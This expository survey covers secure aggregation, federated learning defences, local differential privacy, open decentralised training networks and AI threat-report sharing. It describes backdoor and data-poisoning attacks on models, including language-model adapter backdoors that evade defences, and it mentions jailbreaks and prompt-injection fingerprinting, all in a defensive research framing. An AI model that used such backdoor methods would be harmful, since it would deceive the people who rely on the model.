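*The Distributed Aggregation Protocol* (Geoghegan, 2024) describes Divvi Up, a service that collects usage statistics by splitting each measurement between two servers that don't share their data. Divvi Up's engineers have worked since 2021 on a common protocol, DAP, so that different organisations can run the two servers with different software. Thomson (2026), of Mozilla, has proposed extending DAP for the Attribution API, a browser interface for measuring advertising. The extension adds random noise to the sums to protect individuals.

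DAP is still a draft at the IETF, which develops internet standards. The working group has finished most of its discussion of the version dated 21 October 2026, but the draft's status page lists a write-up, an expert review and a referenced document as outstanding. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026), a separate draft, contains the cryptography behind DAP. Its August version specifies Prio3, a general system based on Prio, and Poplar1, a method for finding common values. This second draft's intended status is informational, so it would not itself become an internet standard.

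Geoghegan and colleagues list several attacks that the protocol doesn't prevent. The servers share a secret key for checking proofs, and a site that learns this key can forge a proof for an invalid report. An attacker can also pose as many sites, each sending valid reports. They suggest that sites authenticate themselves and that servers limit how many reports each site may send, but they don't require these measures, because an app without user accounts may have no way to tell its users apart.

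Even if the two servers have separate operators, both may store unencrypted shares with the same cloud provider, which can then combine the shares to recover the reports.

### Limiting the size of a hidden model update

Federated learning often has only one coordinator, and the reports are long lists of numbers. Lycklama and colleagues designed RoFL for this case. It limits the vector length (norm) of each update. This has the same effect as centred clipping with zero as the reference, except that the sites clip their own updates and must prove that they have done so.

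Each site sends a *commitment* to every number in its update. A commitment hides a number but prevents the site from changing it later. For a number *w* and a mask *r*, the main part of the commitment is *g*^*w* × *h*^*r*, where *g* and *h* are fixed and public. If the coordinator multiplies the commitments from two sites, it gets

*g*^(*w*₁ + *w*₂) × *h*^(*r*₁ + *r*₂),

which is a commitment to the sum. It can therefore add up the updates without reading them. Once it learns the sum of the masks, it can remove them and recover the sum of the updates.

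The sites also prove that every number is within an allowed range. To limit the length of the whole update, they commit to the squares of the numbers too, and prove that the squares add up to no more than the limit. The range proofs are still necessary because this arithmetic also works with remainders. A site could otherwise use an enormous number to make the sum of squares wrap around to a small value.

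Honest updates usually shrink as training progresses, so the coordinator needs to adjust its limit on their length. Lycklama and colleagues let the sites report the lengths of their updates openly. They then set the limit at 1.5 times the median length. The lengths reveal little about the data, and the median remains reliable when some of them are false.

In a test with 8,192 numbers and the simpler limit on each number, a site took 5.5 seconds to make its proof, and the coordinator took 0.57 seconds to check it. The commitments and proof took up about 1.6 megabytes, nearly 50 times the size of the numbers themselves at four bytes each. Proving time is proportional to the number of parameters, so making the proof for a network with 273,000 parameters would take about three minutes per round.

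To save time, the coordinator can ask for proofs on only a random selection of the numbers, chosen after the sites have committed to them. If 1% of a site's 8,192 numbers are too large and the coordinator checks 5% of them, it misses the violation about 1.5% of the time. But if the site makes only one number too large, the coordinator misses it 95% of the time. The shortcut also doesn't work for the limit on total length, because one unchecked number can make the sum wrap around.

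### Sites that check each other

*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) points out that RoFL needs every site's masks to recover the sum, so a single invalid update can force the coordinator to abandon the round. An attacker could stop training entirely by sending one every round. Lycklama and colleagues say the coordinator flags and discards a site that fails the check, but they also describe cases where it must restart the round.

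EIFFeL removes invalid updates and sums the rest. It uses the same kind of proof as Prio, but the sites do the servers' work. Suppose there are 100 sites and up to ten may be corrupted. To share a number, a site picks a random polynomial of degree ten whose value at 0 is that number, and gives each site one point on the curve. Any eleven points determine the curve, but ten corrupted sites that pool their points learn nothing about the number.

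Even if ten sites return false points, only the true curve fits the other 90. The coordinator can therefore correct the errors, both when it checks a proof and when it recovers the final sum. This works only if fewer than about a third of the sites are corrupted. If between a third and half are corrupted, the coordinator can detect invalid updates but can't reliably remove them.

EIFFeL can enforce any public rule that applies to one update at a time. For instance, the coordinator can compute its own update from a public dataset and require each site's update to lie within a certain distance of it. EIFFeL cannot run Krum, which compares updates with one another. An earlier system called BREA can, but it reveals the distance between every pair of updates. With 250 sites, a round took 18.5 times as long with BREA as with EIFFeL.

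A round of EIFFeL took 2.4 seconds with 100 sites, ten of them corrupted, and updates of 1,000 numbers. With updates of 10,000 numbers, each site had to exchange 132 megabytes of data, although the update itself takes up only 40 kilobytes. The amount of data grows in proportion to the length of the update, so each site would have to exchange about 13 gigabytes per round for an update of a million numbers.

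Roy Chowdhury and colleagues therefore compressed the updates before sharing them. They reduced updates for a network with 273,000 parameters to 10,000 numbers, which lowered the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 7%. On simpler image collections, compression had little effect on accuracy.

### What a size limit does not stop

Lycklama and colleagues tested whether attackers could still plant backdoors. In one test, the attacker wanted a digit classifier to read sevens as ones. Thirty sites took part in each round, and one was corrupted. Without a limit on the size of updates, this site could plant the backdoor in a single round by making its update 30 times as large. With a suitable limit, it failed even when it took part in every round, and the model's ordinary accuracy hardly changed.

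The result was different for rare images. When the attacker targeted only sevens written in the European style, the backdoor worked on half of them after 75 rounds, despite the limit. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, the attacker tried to make the model classify Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, and succeeded 50% of the time after about 500 rounds. Honest sites correct the model's mistakes on common images, but few of them have any of the rare ones, so small false updates can build up over many rounds.

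An attacker can do this without sending unusual updates. A site can follow the procedure exactly but train on mislabelled images. Its update is then valid but false, like a false height within the allowed range. An attacker can also make common images rare by adding a small pattern to them. When Lycklama and colleagues did this, the backdoor's success rate on digits rose by more than 85%.

A method that blocked all such updates would also prevent the model from learning honest but rare examples. Lycklama and colleagues still recommend a size limit because it stops the easiest attacks. They argue that a slow attack requires corrupted sites to take part repeatedly, which is difficult if the coordinator chooses a few participants from a very large number. If it picks 30 sites at random each round and 1% of all sites are corrupted, about 26% of rounds include at least one corrupted site.

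The limit also applies to each site separately, so an attacker who controls more participants has more influence. In the digit test, the attack on ordinary sevens almost always failed when 6.6% of the participants were corrupted, but succeeded more than half the time at 26.7%. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) therefore examines backdoor attacks in which one attacker poses as many sites. Ten false sites, each with a valid proof, can together add ten times the permitted length to the sum.

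### Sums of small groups

To get values it can compare, a coordinator can divide the sites into groups, learn the sum for each group, and take the median of the group averages. As in bucketing, the median tolerates fewer corrupted sites when the groups are larger. If 1,000 sites are in groups of ten, it withstands any 49 corrupted sites, but only nine if they are in groups of 50.

Summing reports in small groups weakens privacy. Suppose each site answers a yes/no question and 30% answer yes. The probability that all ten sites in a group answer no is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. Among 100 such groups, about three will have a sum of zero, which tells the coordinator the answer of every site in them. For a group of 50, the probability is less than one in 50 million. A small group's sum also narrows down which sites may have answered yes when it isn't zero.

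A dishonest coordinator can do more harm by choosing the groups. It can put one honest site in a group with nine false ones whose answers it knows, then subtract those answers from the sum to get the honest site's answer. DAP requires a minimum group size but lets each application set the number. Geoghegan and colleagues warn of both small groups and false members, and suggest that both servers check that a group contains enough different sites. This check again requires some form of authentication.

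Randomly regrouping the sites makes it harder for an attacker to exploit a particular arrangement, but the coordinator learns more about individual sites from each new set of sums. With 1,000 sites in groups of ten, the coordinator gets 100 equations per round. If the sites' answers stay the same, about eleven rounds are usually enough to work out all 1,000 answers.

In the simplest version of this attack, described by Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, the attacker compares a sum over all sites with a later sum that leaves out one of them. DAP counts each report only once, but this doesn't protect a site that sends a new report with the same answer in every round. The servers can protect such sites by adding random noise to each sum, though this makes the sums somewhat less accurate.

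### When each site adds its own noise

In *local differential privacy*, the sites add the noise themselves, so they don't have to trust a server to do it. Changing a site's true answer may change the probability of any message it sends by at most a factor of *e*^*ε*, so a smaller *ε* means more privacy. Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, cite systems at Google and Apple that collect data this way.

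The classic method for a yes/no question is *randomised response*. With *ε* = 1, a site sends its true answer with probability *e*/(1 + *e*), or 73.1%, and the opposite answer with probability 26.9%. The ratio of these probabilities is *e*, as required. A site can always claim that chance determined its answer.

The coordinator must correct for the false answers. If nobody's true answer is yes, 26.9% of the messages will still be yes on average, and if everybody's is yes, 73.1% will be. The coordinator stretches this interval of 46.2 percentage points to cover the full range from 0% to 100%. To do this, it counts each message *y*, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, as

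(*y* − 0.269)/0.462.

A message of yes therefore counts as 1.58 and a message of no as −0.58. For an honest site, these values average out to its true answer, 1 or 0. A corrupted site doesn't have to draw at random. By choosing its message, it can change the total by 1.58 + 0.58 = 2.16, while in a plain count it could change the total by only 1. In general, the factor is

(*e*^*ε* + 1)/(*e*^*ε* − 1),

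which rises to about 20 for *ε* = 0.1.

With 100 corrupted sites out of 10,000 and 30% of the honest sites answering yes, the attackers can move the coordinator's estimate anywhere from about 29.1% to 31.3%, apart from random error. That range is 2.16 percentage points wide instead of one. The random error is about one percentage point, so it partly hides the attack. With a million sites and the same share of corruption, the random error falls to about 0.1 points, but the attackers' range is still 2.16 points.

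Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh describe randomised response as robust because each phone can change the sum of the noisy answers by at most one. This is true, but the coordinator has to correct the sum for the noise, and the correction magnifies each phone's effect. In their example of a phone company counting users of a sensitive app, each phone flips its answer with a probability of 49%, so the coordinator must multiply any difference in the sum by 50. About 400 phones that always send yes would add 10,000 users to the estimate.

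Cheu and colleagues prove that the problem isn't specific to this method. It affects every local method in which each site sends one message without first receiving anything that depends on the other sites' messages. If *m* of *n* sites are corrupted and each has a yes/no answer, no such method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of

1/(*ε*√*n*) + *m*/(*εn*).

The first term is the random error and the second is the error from manipulation. Privacy requires a site's message to depend only weakly on its answer, so the coordinator must treat small differences in the messages as evidence of large differences in the answers. Corrupted sites can create these small differences, and the coordinator cannot identify those sites from their messages.

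The problem is worse when there are many possible answers. If each site reports one of *d* words, attackers can shift the estimated frequencies by about *m*√*d*/(*εn*) in L1 distance, ignoring logarithmic factors. If they only lied about their words and otherwise followed the method, the largest shift would be about *m*/*n*. With *ε* = 1 and 10,000 words, the first shift is 100 times larger than the second, so corrupting about 1% of the sites could make the estimate useless.

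For an average gradient, the factor √*d* disappears if the coordinator uses the best method. Cheu and colleagues found that popular methods were often much easier to manipulate than the best ones, even when both were equally accurate with honest sites. They suggest software checks to confirm that each site adds its noise correctly, or cryptography so that the sites don't have to add noise.

Prio makes the second option possible because each server can add noise to its total of the valid reports before publishing it. With *ε* = 1 and two servers that each add enough noise on their own, the typical error in a yes/no count is about two, however many sites take part. At the same *ε*, randomised response with 10,000 sites gives a typical error of about 96. Each corrupted site can still change the count by at most one before the servers add noise.

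### Privacy can also limit an attacker

When the servers add the noise, differential privacy provides some robustness. Replacing one site's report can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of *e*^*ε*, so replacing *m* reports can change it by at most a factor of *e*^(*mε*). Suppose a private method has a 0.01% chance of making a serious error when all sites are honest, and *ε* is 0.1. Ten corrupted sites can raise this chance to at most 0.027%, whatever they report.

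A hundred corrupted sites could raise it by a factor of about 22,000, making the guarantee useless. The guarantee protects against roughly 1/*ε* corrupted sites, which may be a tiny fraction of a large system. To tolerate a fixed fraction, a method needs additional protection, as in Kamath and colleagues' work on private estimates from batches.

Local methods don't get the same benefit, because their guarantee applies only to sites that randomise their answers correctly. If a site lies about its answer but follows the method, the probabilities of its messages change by at most a factor of *e*^*ε*. But a corrupted site can skip the random draw and send "yes" every time.

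In model training, noise may also help against slow backdoors. Lycklama and colleagues expect it to make a model less likely to memorise rare examples, including those an attacker plants. But it would also make the model less accurate on honest sites with unusual data.

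## Corruption in practice: phone fleets and open training networks

Lycklama and colleagues' argument for a size limit relies on corrupted sites rarely taking part, and how often they do depends on how hard it is to control a site. To add a false phone to a large fleet, an attacker needs a real phone or control of someone else's. On an open training network, where strangers are paid to help train a language model, anyone can register, and one person can register under several names.

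### What it costs to corrupt a phone

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argued that research on robust aggregation had assumed far too much corruption. Work on leading attacks assumed that up to 25% of sites were corrupted, and work on leading defences assumed up to 50%. Google's keyboard app, Gboard, uses federated learning to predict the next word and has about a billion installations. An attacker who corrupted 25% of them would control about 250 million phones.

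Shejwalkar and colleagues consider two kinds of attacker realistic. A *data poisoner* puts false examples on a phone but can't change its software, so the app still computes the update correctly from the bad data. A *model poisoner* breaks into the phone, sees the shared model and can send any update. They think a data poisoner could plausibly control up to 0.1% of phones, which is a million for Gboard, and a model poisoner up to 0.01%, or 100,000.

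These limits come from surveys and discussions with experts, not from counts of corrupted phones, and two of the four authors worked at Google. The limits are based on the expense and difficulty of corrupting phones. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and modify them, rent a network of hijacked devices, or exploit security holes through a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade security software and keep up with frequent changes to the training code.

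At $25 each, 250 million phones would cost more than $6 billion, but 100,000 would cost only $2.5 million, which a government or a large competitor could afford. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a team with these skills could use the same access to steal passwords, commit fraud or install ransomware. That is a good reason to expect few attacks for money, but some attackers could have a political motive. They also note that an insider at the company that makes the app might corrupt more than 10% of phones. Such a person would probably control the coordinator too, in which case no aggregation rule would help.

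### Limiting the size of updates

Shejwalkar and colleagues ran simulations on FEMNIST (handwritten characters), CIFAR-10 (photographs) and Purchase (shopping records). Each simulation had between 1,000 and 34,000 phones, of which the coordinator chose 25 to 50 in each round. Their model poisoner trained the model to raise its loss on honest data, then scaled the update to do as much harm as the aggregation rule allowed.

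The simplest defence they tested is *norm-bounding*, the same limit on length that RoFL enforces on encrypted updates. The coordinator shortens any update that exceeds the limit and then averages all the updates. This takes much less computation when the coordinator can read the updates.

No attack at the plausible corruption rates lowered accuracy by more than about one percentage point with norm-bounding, MultiKrum or the trimmed mean. The same was true in most settings with 1% of phones corrupted. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds, where a model poisoner controlled 0.1% of phones (ten times the plausible rate), accuracy fell by less than 5% with norm-bounding and not at all with the other two rules. Norm-bounding needs about as much computation as a plain average, whereas MultiKrum compares about 12.5 million pairs of updates when 5,000 phones take part in a round.

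Much of the protection comes from choosing few phones per round. If 0.01% of phones are corrupted and 50 take part, only one round in 200 includes a corrupted phone. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even the plain mean is highly robust in practice, but their evidence for this is weaker. They score each attack by the highest accuracy the model reaches during training. Against the plain mean, a model poisoner can multiply its update by a huge number such as 10²⁰, and they acknowledge that the first such update stops all further learning. A good score may therefore describe the model just before it was ruined. The coordinator would have to notice the collapse and restore an earlier version, and would face another attack about 200 rounds later.

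The paper also gives two different results for the plain mean on FEMNIST. When a model poisoner controls 0.01% of phones, accuracy falls from 83.4% to 73.4% according to the introduction, but by about two points according to the results section. The evidence for using a size limit is much more consistent.

Limiting the amount of data per phone helps against data poisoners. The average honest phone had about 20 examples in FEMNIST and 50 in CIFAR-10, while the strongest data poisoners used 20,000 and 50,000 false ones. When Shejwalkar and colleagues allowed at most 100 times the normal amount, the attacks had almost no effect on either dataset with up to 1% of phones corrupted, even under the plain mean. The app can enforce this limit because a data poisoner doesn't control it.

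For groups of up to 100 banks or hospitals, they report that data poisoning was completely ineffective. They did not test model poisoning in this setting. They argue that it is unlikely because the members are bound by contracts and have professionally maintained systems.

### Backdoors and rare inputs

All these tests measure attacks that try to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. Shejwalkar and colleagues excluded backdoors, so their conclusion doesn't apply to them. Suppose an attacker wants a keyboard to suggest a certain company's name after a phrase that appears in one message out of 10,000. Even if the backdoor always works, it lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. A test that treats any loss below one point as negligible can't detect it.

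A size limit doesn't reliably prevent this either, as Lycklama and colleagues' test with European-style sevens showed. But the backdoor in that test took 75 rounds, each with a corrupted site. If 0.1% of phones are corrupted and the coordinator chooses 30 at random, only about 3% of rounds include a corrupted phone, so 75 such rounds would take about 2,500 rounds of training, or about 25,000 if 0.01% are corrupted. Honest updates in between might also undo some of the damage. Low corruption rates should therefore slow backdoors too, although neither group tested this combination.

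More recent work looks at language models. Sites can jointly *fine-tune* an existing model, or train it further on their own examples. *FedGraph* (2026) explains that an attacker who controls a site can choose the words that trigger the backdoor, the share of false examples, the training procedure and which updates to send. The paper describes the effect of backdoors on federated fine-tuning as underexplored.

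One result suggests that counting corrupted phones may be the wrong test. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that Zhao and others planted a backdoor by spreading false examples across honest sites. The examples made up less than 10% of the training data, and the attack succeeded more than 85% of the time. Existing federated defences missed it because their designers had assumed that the sites themselves would be malicious. The attack resembles the earlier case of a few false words on every phone, in which no report stands out.

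A data share near 10% would be very high for an attacker who had to corrupt phones one by one. But honest sites might all download the same poisoned collection of examples, and the attacker would then need no phones. The result is therefore consistent with Shejwalkar and colleagues' estimate of what phones cost, because an attacker can avoid that cost when sites share a data source.

### Gauntlet: paying for a lower loss

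Open training networks can't assume that contributors are costly to corrupt, because contributors may be anonymous from the start. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe Gauntlet, a system that scores contributions and pays for them. It runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own digital token. The coordinator, which Bittensor calls a validator, works as follows:

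1. It assigns each site its own portion of the training text. The site trains on this text, and on more if it likes, then publishes a proposed change to the model within a short time window.
2. The coordinator picks a few sites at random. It applies a scaled-down version of each site's change to its own copy of the model and measures how much the loss falls on a random sample of text.
3. It ranks these sites by the result and updates their ratings with OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games.
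4. It repeats the loss test on the text it assigned to the site. It records +1 if the change helps more on this text than on the random sample, and −1 if it helps less, and keeps a running average of these values.
5. It multiplies the rating by the running average to get the site's score.

If the loss is 2.500 before a change and 2.498 after it, the change scores 0.002. A harmful change that raises the loss to 2.530 scores −0.030. The coordinator uses ratings because raw scores vary widely from round to round, even for a site that always works the same way, while rankings within a round are more consistent.

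Step 4 addresses two ways to get paid without doing the work. Contributions are public, so a site can copy another site's change and submit it before the window closes. One participant can also register many times and submit the same change under each name. A copied change should help no more on the copier's assigned text than on any other text, so the running average and the score should stay near zero. But only the sign of the difference counts, so a site might be able to copy a change and add just enough training on its own text to pass.

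A faster set of checks covers more sites. The coordinator confirms that a site's change arrived on time and in the right format, and compares a few of the site's model parameters with its own to check that both have the same version. Each time a site fails, the coordinator multiplies that site's running average by 0.75, so five failures in a row reduce the average to 24% of its earlier value.

To calculate payments, the coordinator subtracts the lowest score from every score, squares the results and pays each site in proportion to its squared result. Suppose four sites score 5, 4, 2 and 1. Subtracting 1 and squaring gives 16, 9, 1 and 0, so the sites receive about 62%, 35%, 4% and 0% of the payment. Only the top 15 sites affect the model, and they all have equal weight.

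Gauntlet also needs protection against a single bad contribution, because a site may do damage before its score falls. If the coordinator tests five sites per round and 25 are active, it tests each one only about every fifth round. The coordinator therefore scales all contributions to the same length before combining them, then keeps only the sign of each entry in the combined change, so every parameter moves by a fixed amount. Lidin and colleagues list two remaining risks: malicious behaviour that the scores don't detect, and a harmful value that gets in before the site loses its place.

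An open network using Gauntlet trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. The model scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, the same as a comparison model trained conventionally on 15 machines. On two other tests, the models were within half a point of each other. The open network may have used more data, an estimated 100 to 200 billion tokens (words or parts of words) compared with 120 billion. Its model's loss fell faster than the conventional model's in the first half of training, which suggests that some contributors did more than the standard script required.

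Lidin and colleagues describe the kinds of cheating they designed Gauntlet to prevent, but don't say how many sites cheated or how many they caught. They say that equal scaling "significantly reduced the impact of byzantine peers", without giving figures. In a simulation, a site that trained on twice as much data correctly received a higher rating, and one that was three rounds behind received a lower one. Neither site was trying to deceive the coordinator.

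### Larger open runs

The same group later used Gauntlet to train a much larger model. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that they trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Two earlier training runs over the internet, INTELLECT-1 (10 billion parameters) and Psyche Consilience (40 billion), accepted only approved contributors. Anyone could join the Covenant-72B run, but each contributor was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, which are expensive data-centre chips.

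On average, 24.4 sites were active in each round and the coordinator used the work of 16.9. The system keeps spare contributors ready and uses at most 20, so the 7.5 left out include honest sites as well as any cheats.

At least 70 identities contributed during the run. Lidin and colleagues call this a lower bound on the number of participants, because an identity can change owners. But one participant can hold several identities, so there could have been fewer than 70 participants.

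Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, slightly higher than the 65.6% scored by Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. On HellaSwag it scored lower, at 80.6% against 84.3%. Clark (2026) wrote in the newsletter *ImportAI 449* that the model would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but seemed a little old-fashioned in 2026.

A larger model doesn't necessarily mean a more open network. 0G Labs (2026) announced that it had trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025, using technology developed with China Mobile. The company calls this the record for decentralised training, but the claim is about size and communication speed, not protection against hostile contributors. The company has since begun training the model again in public. *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion article in Fair Observer, reports that the Pluralis network trained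 a model with eight billion parameters in June 2026 on thousands of processors, including ordinary gaming hardware. That model is much smaller than Covenant-72B, but the hardware is closer to what a member of the public might own.

BTC-ECHO's *Anthropic-Gründer horcht auf* cites an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which found that decentralised training runs were about 1,000 times smaller than those for leading models. They were growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for runs for leading models. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five years, but growth that fast rarely lasts that long.

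The figures for individual runs come from the operators or from people promoting the technology. Outsiders can check some of them. For example, Covenant-72B's developers have published the model, so anyone can repeat the benchmark tests. But a finished model doesn't show how many contributors cheated, or whether one of them planted a backdoor.

### INTELLECT-2: checking text instead of gradients

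A network can also give strangers work that is easier to check. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 32 billion parameters to solve mathematics and programming problems. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. Outside contributors generated the answers, and a trusted group of machines computed all the gradients. Contributors therefore could not send false gradients, but they still did a large share of the computation, because generating answers took about 4.5 times as much computation as training on them.

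The main risk was that contributors would save money by using a smaller model or altering the text. To prevent this, contributors use a method called TOPLOC, sending the text with a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values taken every 32 tokens. A trusted machine runs the finished text through the correct model and compares the fingerprints. Checking can be up to 100 times faster than generating because the trusted machine can process the whole text at once, while the contributor had to produce it one token at a time.

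A contributor could write the text with a small model and then run it through the correct one to get a valid fingerprint. The checker therefore also looks at the probability the correct model gave each token. If a smaller model wrote the text, many of these probabilities are near zero. Another check catches contributors who cut answers short to save computation. A text must either reach the maximum length or end with a stop marker that the model gave a probability above 10%.

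A fixed formula assigns problems based on the contributor's address, the training step and the number of answers already submitted, so contributors can't choose easy ones. The coordinator checks a random selection of submissions. If one fails, the coordinator rejects the file, penalises the contributor and removes it from the network. Producing the fingerprints slowed contributors by about 1%, and checking usually took less than a minute.

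These checks establish only which model wrote the text. Contributors also ran the model's programs on their own machines and reported the resulting rewards. Jaghouar and colleagues say that the coordinator checks whether these values are within the allowed range. If it does nothing more, a contributor could mark a wrong answer as correct, just as a site in a survey can falsely report a height of 250 cm. A contributor with spare computing power could also generate several genuine answers to a problem and submit only the worst. The operators of INTELLECT-2 wrote the report on it themselves, and their account of the checks doesn't include how many contributors failed them.

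### When identities are free

No aggregation rule can help once a Sybil attacker, posing as many sites, supplies half of the reports. If new accounts are free, recruiting more honest sites doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can register more accounts.

Shejwalkar and colleagues' low rates assume that the provider has already solved this problem. They say that if an attacker can run millions of fake accounts, the provider should improve its identity checks before using federated learning. On phones, one such check is *device attestation*, in which the operating system helps confirm that the app is running on a genuine, unmodified device. A false identity then costs at least as much as a phone. But attestation can't verify the data on a genuine phone, so it does more against model poisoners than against data poisoners. It also suits open networks poorly, since Gauntlet is designed to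 accept contributors without approval or identification.

Gauntlet lets anyone register, but a site affects the model only if its work is among the best. Squaring the scores is also meant to discourage participants from splitting their machines among several accounts. Suppose one machine scores 1 above the lowest. If ten machines working together score 10 above it, they count for 100 in the payment formula, compared with 10 for ten separate accounts. But Gauntlet's ratings come from rankings, so ten times the computation may not produce ten times the score. If the ten machines together score only 3, they count for 9, and splitting pays slightly better.

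Paying participants by the measured value of their work is effective against those who want money for no work, but less so against someone willing to do good work for a chance to change the model. Covenant-72B counted an average of about 17 contributions per round, so nine would have been a majority. At the minimum of eight B200 processors per site, an attacker would have needed about 72, and the network would have paid for the useful part of the work. The attacker could then add a backdoor that has no effect on ordinary text. The random text used for scoring would be unlikely to contain the trigger, so the loss would hardly change. Lidin and colleagues reported no test of this attack for the original Gauntlet run.

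Spot checks and deposits can make cheating unprofitable. As with RoFL's random checks, a single false result usually escapes, but a contributor who cheats often is likely to be caught. If a removed contributor can return under a new name, removal is a weak penalty, and losing a deposit is a stronger one. Suppose each undetected false result saves a dollar of computation. With 5% of results checked, the average gain before penalties is 95 cents per false result, so cheating stops paying once the contributor loses more than $19 each time it is caught. An attacker who doesn't care about profit may accept the loss.

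A deposit is fair only if the coordinator can prove cheating. INTELLECT-2 comes close to this because it checks whether a fingerprint matches the correct model within a small tolerance. In Gauntlet, a low loss score may only mean that an honest site had an unlucky round. The coordinator could recompute a sample of gradients, but each one would take as much work as the original. Requiring an exact match would also rule out the improvements Gauntlet is meant to reward, such as training on extra data.

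These remedies leave the coordinator in a powerful position. Bittensor requires validators to put down deposits and has a procedure for combining their scores, but in the 2025 version of Gauntlet, the validator with the largest deposit alone supplied the list of sites whose work would count. The network's operators can also disagree about who controls the payments. In April 2026, Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, left Bittensor. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), the company accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves, who also co-wrote the Gauntlet paper, of keeping authority over the network and suspending the issue of tokens to Covenant AI's part of it. In The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), Steeves replied that he had no power to suspend them.

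## AI developers that share threat reports

When AI developers exchange warnings, every contributor is a known company, so freely created identities are not a problem. But such an exchange has few members, the members are competitors, and many reports describe an event that only one member saw. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, runs such an exchange.

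### What Forum members may share

In March 2025, all the Forum's member companies signed a voluntary agreement, described in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their reports must fall into one of three categories:

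- **Vulnerabilities** are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards. Examples include jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model ignore its restrictions, and data poisoning.
- **Threats** are attempts to access or manipulate a model without permission. A report may cover who is behind an attempt and how they work.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

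A company that receives a report may use it only for nine purposes related to safety or security, and not for general product development. The nine purposes are detecting threats, developing models safely, preparing for incidents, evaluating models, improving safeguards, doing safety research, writing internal safety policies, monitoring for misuse and fixing weaknesses in its own systems.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used its information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, which can serve harmless or harmful purposes. It planned to try sharing with companies outside the Forum. In May it added that the exchange had led to concrete improvements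 at member companies. These are the Forum's own accounts, and they don't give the number of reports or the share that proved correct.

None of the documents listed on the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page explains how members handle false or mistaken reports. In the May document, the Forum mentions false positives only as one kind of event that may be too minor for mandatory incident reporting. It also warns against "low-value noise", but this means information without context or clear relevance. Members may have confidential rules for checking and correcting reports, but outsiders can't assess them.

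### Reports about copied models

In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were also using the Forum to share information about *adversarial distillation*. Distillation means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one, which is often much cheaper than training from scratch. AI companies routinely distil their own models, but they object to competitors collecting those models' outputs in breach of their terms of service. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

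Unnamed sources in the article said the companies shared only limited information because they were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed. Antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors, and the suspected attackers are also competitors. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of illicit distillation. The US companies had not yet shown how much of China's progress depended on distillation, but they said the volume of large-scale data requests gave some indication of how common the attacks were.

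Robust aggregation offers little help with this kind of report, because a median protects against a dishonest minority but not against a bias that all contributors share. If all six members would gain from restrictions on the same foreign rivals, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among parties with different interests. This is an inference from the companies' incentives and does not show that any report was false.

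### Matching malicious prompts without revealing them

Privacy rules may prevent a company from sharing the text of an attack, because a prompt can contain personal data. Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025), in *BinaryShield*, address this problem for a company like Microsoft, their employer, which runs several AI services that may not share users' prompts even with each other. When one service detects a *prompt injection*, a text that tries to override a model's instructions, it turns the text into a fingerprint:

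1. It replaces names, account numbers and other personal details with placeholders.
2. It uses a language model to convert the text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The main tests used 768 numbers.
3. It replaces each positive number with 1 and every other number with 0.
4. It flips each of these bits at random with a fixed probability, as in randomised response.

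The service sends the fingerprint to the other services, which fingerprint their own past prompts in the same way. Each one counts the bits that differ between its fingerprints and the one it received, and treats prompts with few differences as possible matches. It reports only the number of matches, so no prompt leaves the service that received it.

At the main setting, each bit flips with probability 11.9%. If two services fingerprint the same prompt separately, their fingerprints differ in about 161 of the 768 bits on average, while two random fingerprints differ in about 384. In a test with ten words replaced in each prompt, the best cut-off was 276 differing bits.

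In the hardest test, Gill and colleagues had a language model rewrite whole attacks. Half of the test pairs were an attack and its paraphrase, and the other half were two unrelated harmless prompts. The method found 95% of the attack pairs, and 92% of its matches were correct. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 0.94, compared with 0.77 for SimHash, an older fingerprinting method. With the strongest noise they tried, the method's F1 score fell to 0.65. They also hid attacks among up to 100,000 prompts, mostly real conversations, and searched for them with 79.2% accuracy, which was 93% of the accuracy achieved with unprotected embeddings.

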